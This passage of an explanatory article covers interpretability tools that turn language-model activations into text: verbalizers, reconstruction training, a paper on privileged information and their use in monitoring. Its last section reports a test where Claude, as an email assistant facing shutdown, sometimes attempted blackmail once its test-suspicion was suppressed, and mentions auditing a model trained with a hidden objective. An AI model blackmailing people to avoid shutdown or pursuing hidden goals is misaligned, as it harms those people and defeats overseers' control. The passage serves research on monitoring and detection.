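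A second check used poetry. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the description of the hidden state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the results to steer the model at the line break. About half the time, the poem then ended with "mouse" or "house".

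This shows that the reconstructor translates words into directions that affect the model. It is weaker evidence that Claude had planned the rabbit, because adding enough "mouse" might change the rhyme whether or not Claude had a plan. The same description quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt. Such inventions are common. For example, a description produced for a text about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

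### The verbalizer's own knowledge

Even a correct description may include information that was not in the hidden states. Suppose a model has read "United States", and a verbalizer that receives its hidden states correctly names the dollar as the country's currency. The hidden states may contain "dollar", or they may contain only "United States" and the verbalizer may have supplied the currency from its own training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether earlier evaluations could distinguish these possibilities. The paper uses "privileged" to mean information that is available from a model's internals but not from prompting it.

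They examined two methods. Patchscopes inserts one token's hidden state into a language model that has had no special training, while LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions about the hidden states of all the tokens. The questions covered six kinds of fact, including currencies, athletes' sports and the constellations that stars belong to. In one control, the same model answered from the original text, without the hidden states. In another, a separate model first reconstructed the text from the hidden states, and an ordinary language model then answered from the reconstruction. The table gives the average share of correct answers across the six kinds.

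| Input for the answering model | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of all tokens (LIT) | 64% | 61% |
| Hidden state of one token (Patchscopes) | 38% | 27% |
| Original text only | 64% | 68% |
| Text reconstructed from all hidden states | 64% | – |

A verbalizer could therefore get these scores by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge. Results on individual tasks differed from the averages. With Llama, LIT beat the text-only control on athletes' sports (84% against 76%) and playing positions (66% against 59%), but did worse on foods' countries of origin (45% against 58%). Reconstructing the text from a single hidden state matched Patchscopes on only about half of the tasks.

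In these tests, the verbalizer and the model under study started as the same model, so they had learned much the same facts. Li and colleagues therefore also created cases in which the verbalizer had learned facts that the other model hadn't. The verbalizer often answered with these facts, as if the other model had learned them too. This is the more serious problem, because such answers misdescribe the model under study. Using a verbalizer from another model family doesn't solve it. When Ministral read Llama's hidden states with LIT, it answered at most 20% of the questions correctly on any of the six tasks.

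The experiments show that these benchmarks cannot establish that verbalizers have access to privileged information, though verbalizers may still have it. The experiments also don't cover the Jacobian lens or natural language autoencoders. The lens has no second model whose knowledge could affect the output, and its words come from the studied model's own vocabulary matrix. A readout can still echo the prompt, which is why the swaps matter so much.

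### What reconstruction training adds

Natural language autoencoders also use a second model, the verbalizer, to describe the hidden state, but the reconstruction score rewards accurate descriptions. A description unrelated to the hidden state would not help the reconstructor, so scores of 0.6 to 0.8 show that the descriptions contain at least some information about that state.

The verbalizer's output may mainly repeat the input. A model computes its hidden states from the input text, and the reconstructor starts as a copy of the layers that computed them. If the verbalizer wrote out the original text, the reconstructor could come close to recomputing the hidden state. The objective therefore rewards repeating the input at least as much as explaining how the model interpreted it.

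The reconstruction objective also does little to prevent false details in the verbalizer's descriptions. If a hidden state records that a text is about a certain dynasty, naming one of its kings may be an efficient way to convey this to the reconstructor, even if the text doesn't mention him. This would raise the score but mislead a person reading the description.

Starting the verbalizer as a copy of the studied model reduces the mismatch in knowledge that Li and colleagues exploited, but it also makes it harder to tell where a description came from. In the Russian example, the verbalizer may have learned the same faulty association as Claude from the same training data. Its description could then be correct about Claude even if it came partly from the verbalizer itself.

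The best evidence that the descriptions go beyond the input comes from an audit of a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. AI agents that could read the descriptions found the cause of the model's misbehaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the training data that caused it. A summary of ordinary prompts would be unlikely to reveal such an objective. Researchers could use Li and colleagues' controls to test more directly where the descriptions' content comes from. They could have a copy of the model write descriptions from the text alone, or remove a fact from the studied model and check whether it disappears from the descriptions.

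### Use in monitoring

Anthropic uses both tools to look for things that Claude doesn't say, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. The Jacobian lens showed "leverage", "scandal" and "threat" as Claude read the emails. Anyone reading those emails might think of these words, so the words alone are weak evidence that Claude had a plan.

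The readouts also included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words, the share of responses in which Claude called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none to 13 in 180. They compared these results with an unaltered model, so part of the change could come simply from disturbing the hidden states, but Claude's suspicion does seem to have influenced its behaviour.

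No one can independently verify whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether descriptions of this suspicion vary as expected. References to being tested appeared more often in descriptions from evaluations than in those from real conversations, and less often after the researchers made an evaluation more realistic. This supports using the descriptions to compare groups of conversations, but gives less assurance about any single description.

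Tools that translate activations into text are increasingly needed because newer models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning. As of December 2026, Anthropic uses monitors based on these tools on models in use, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
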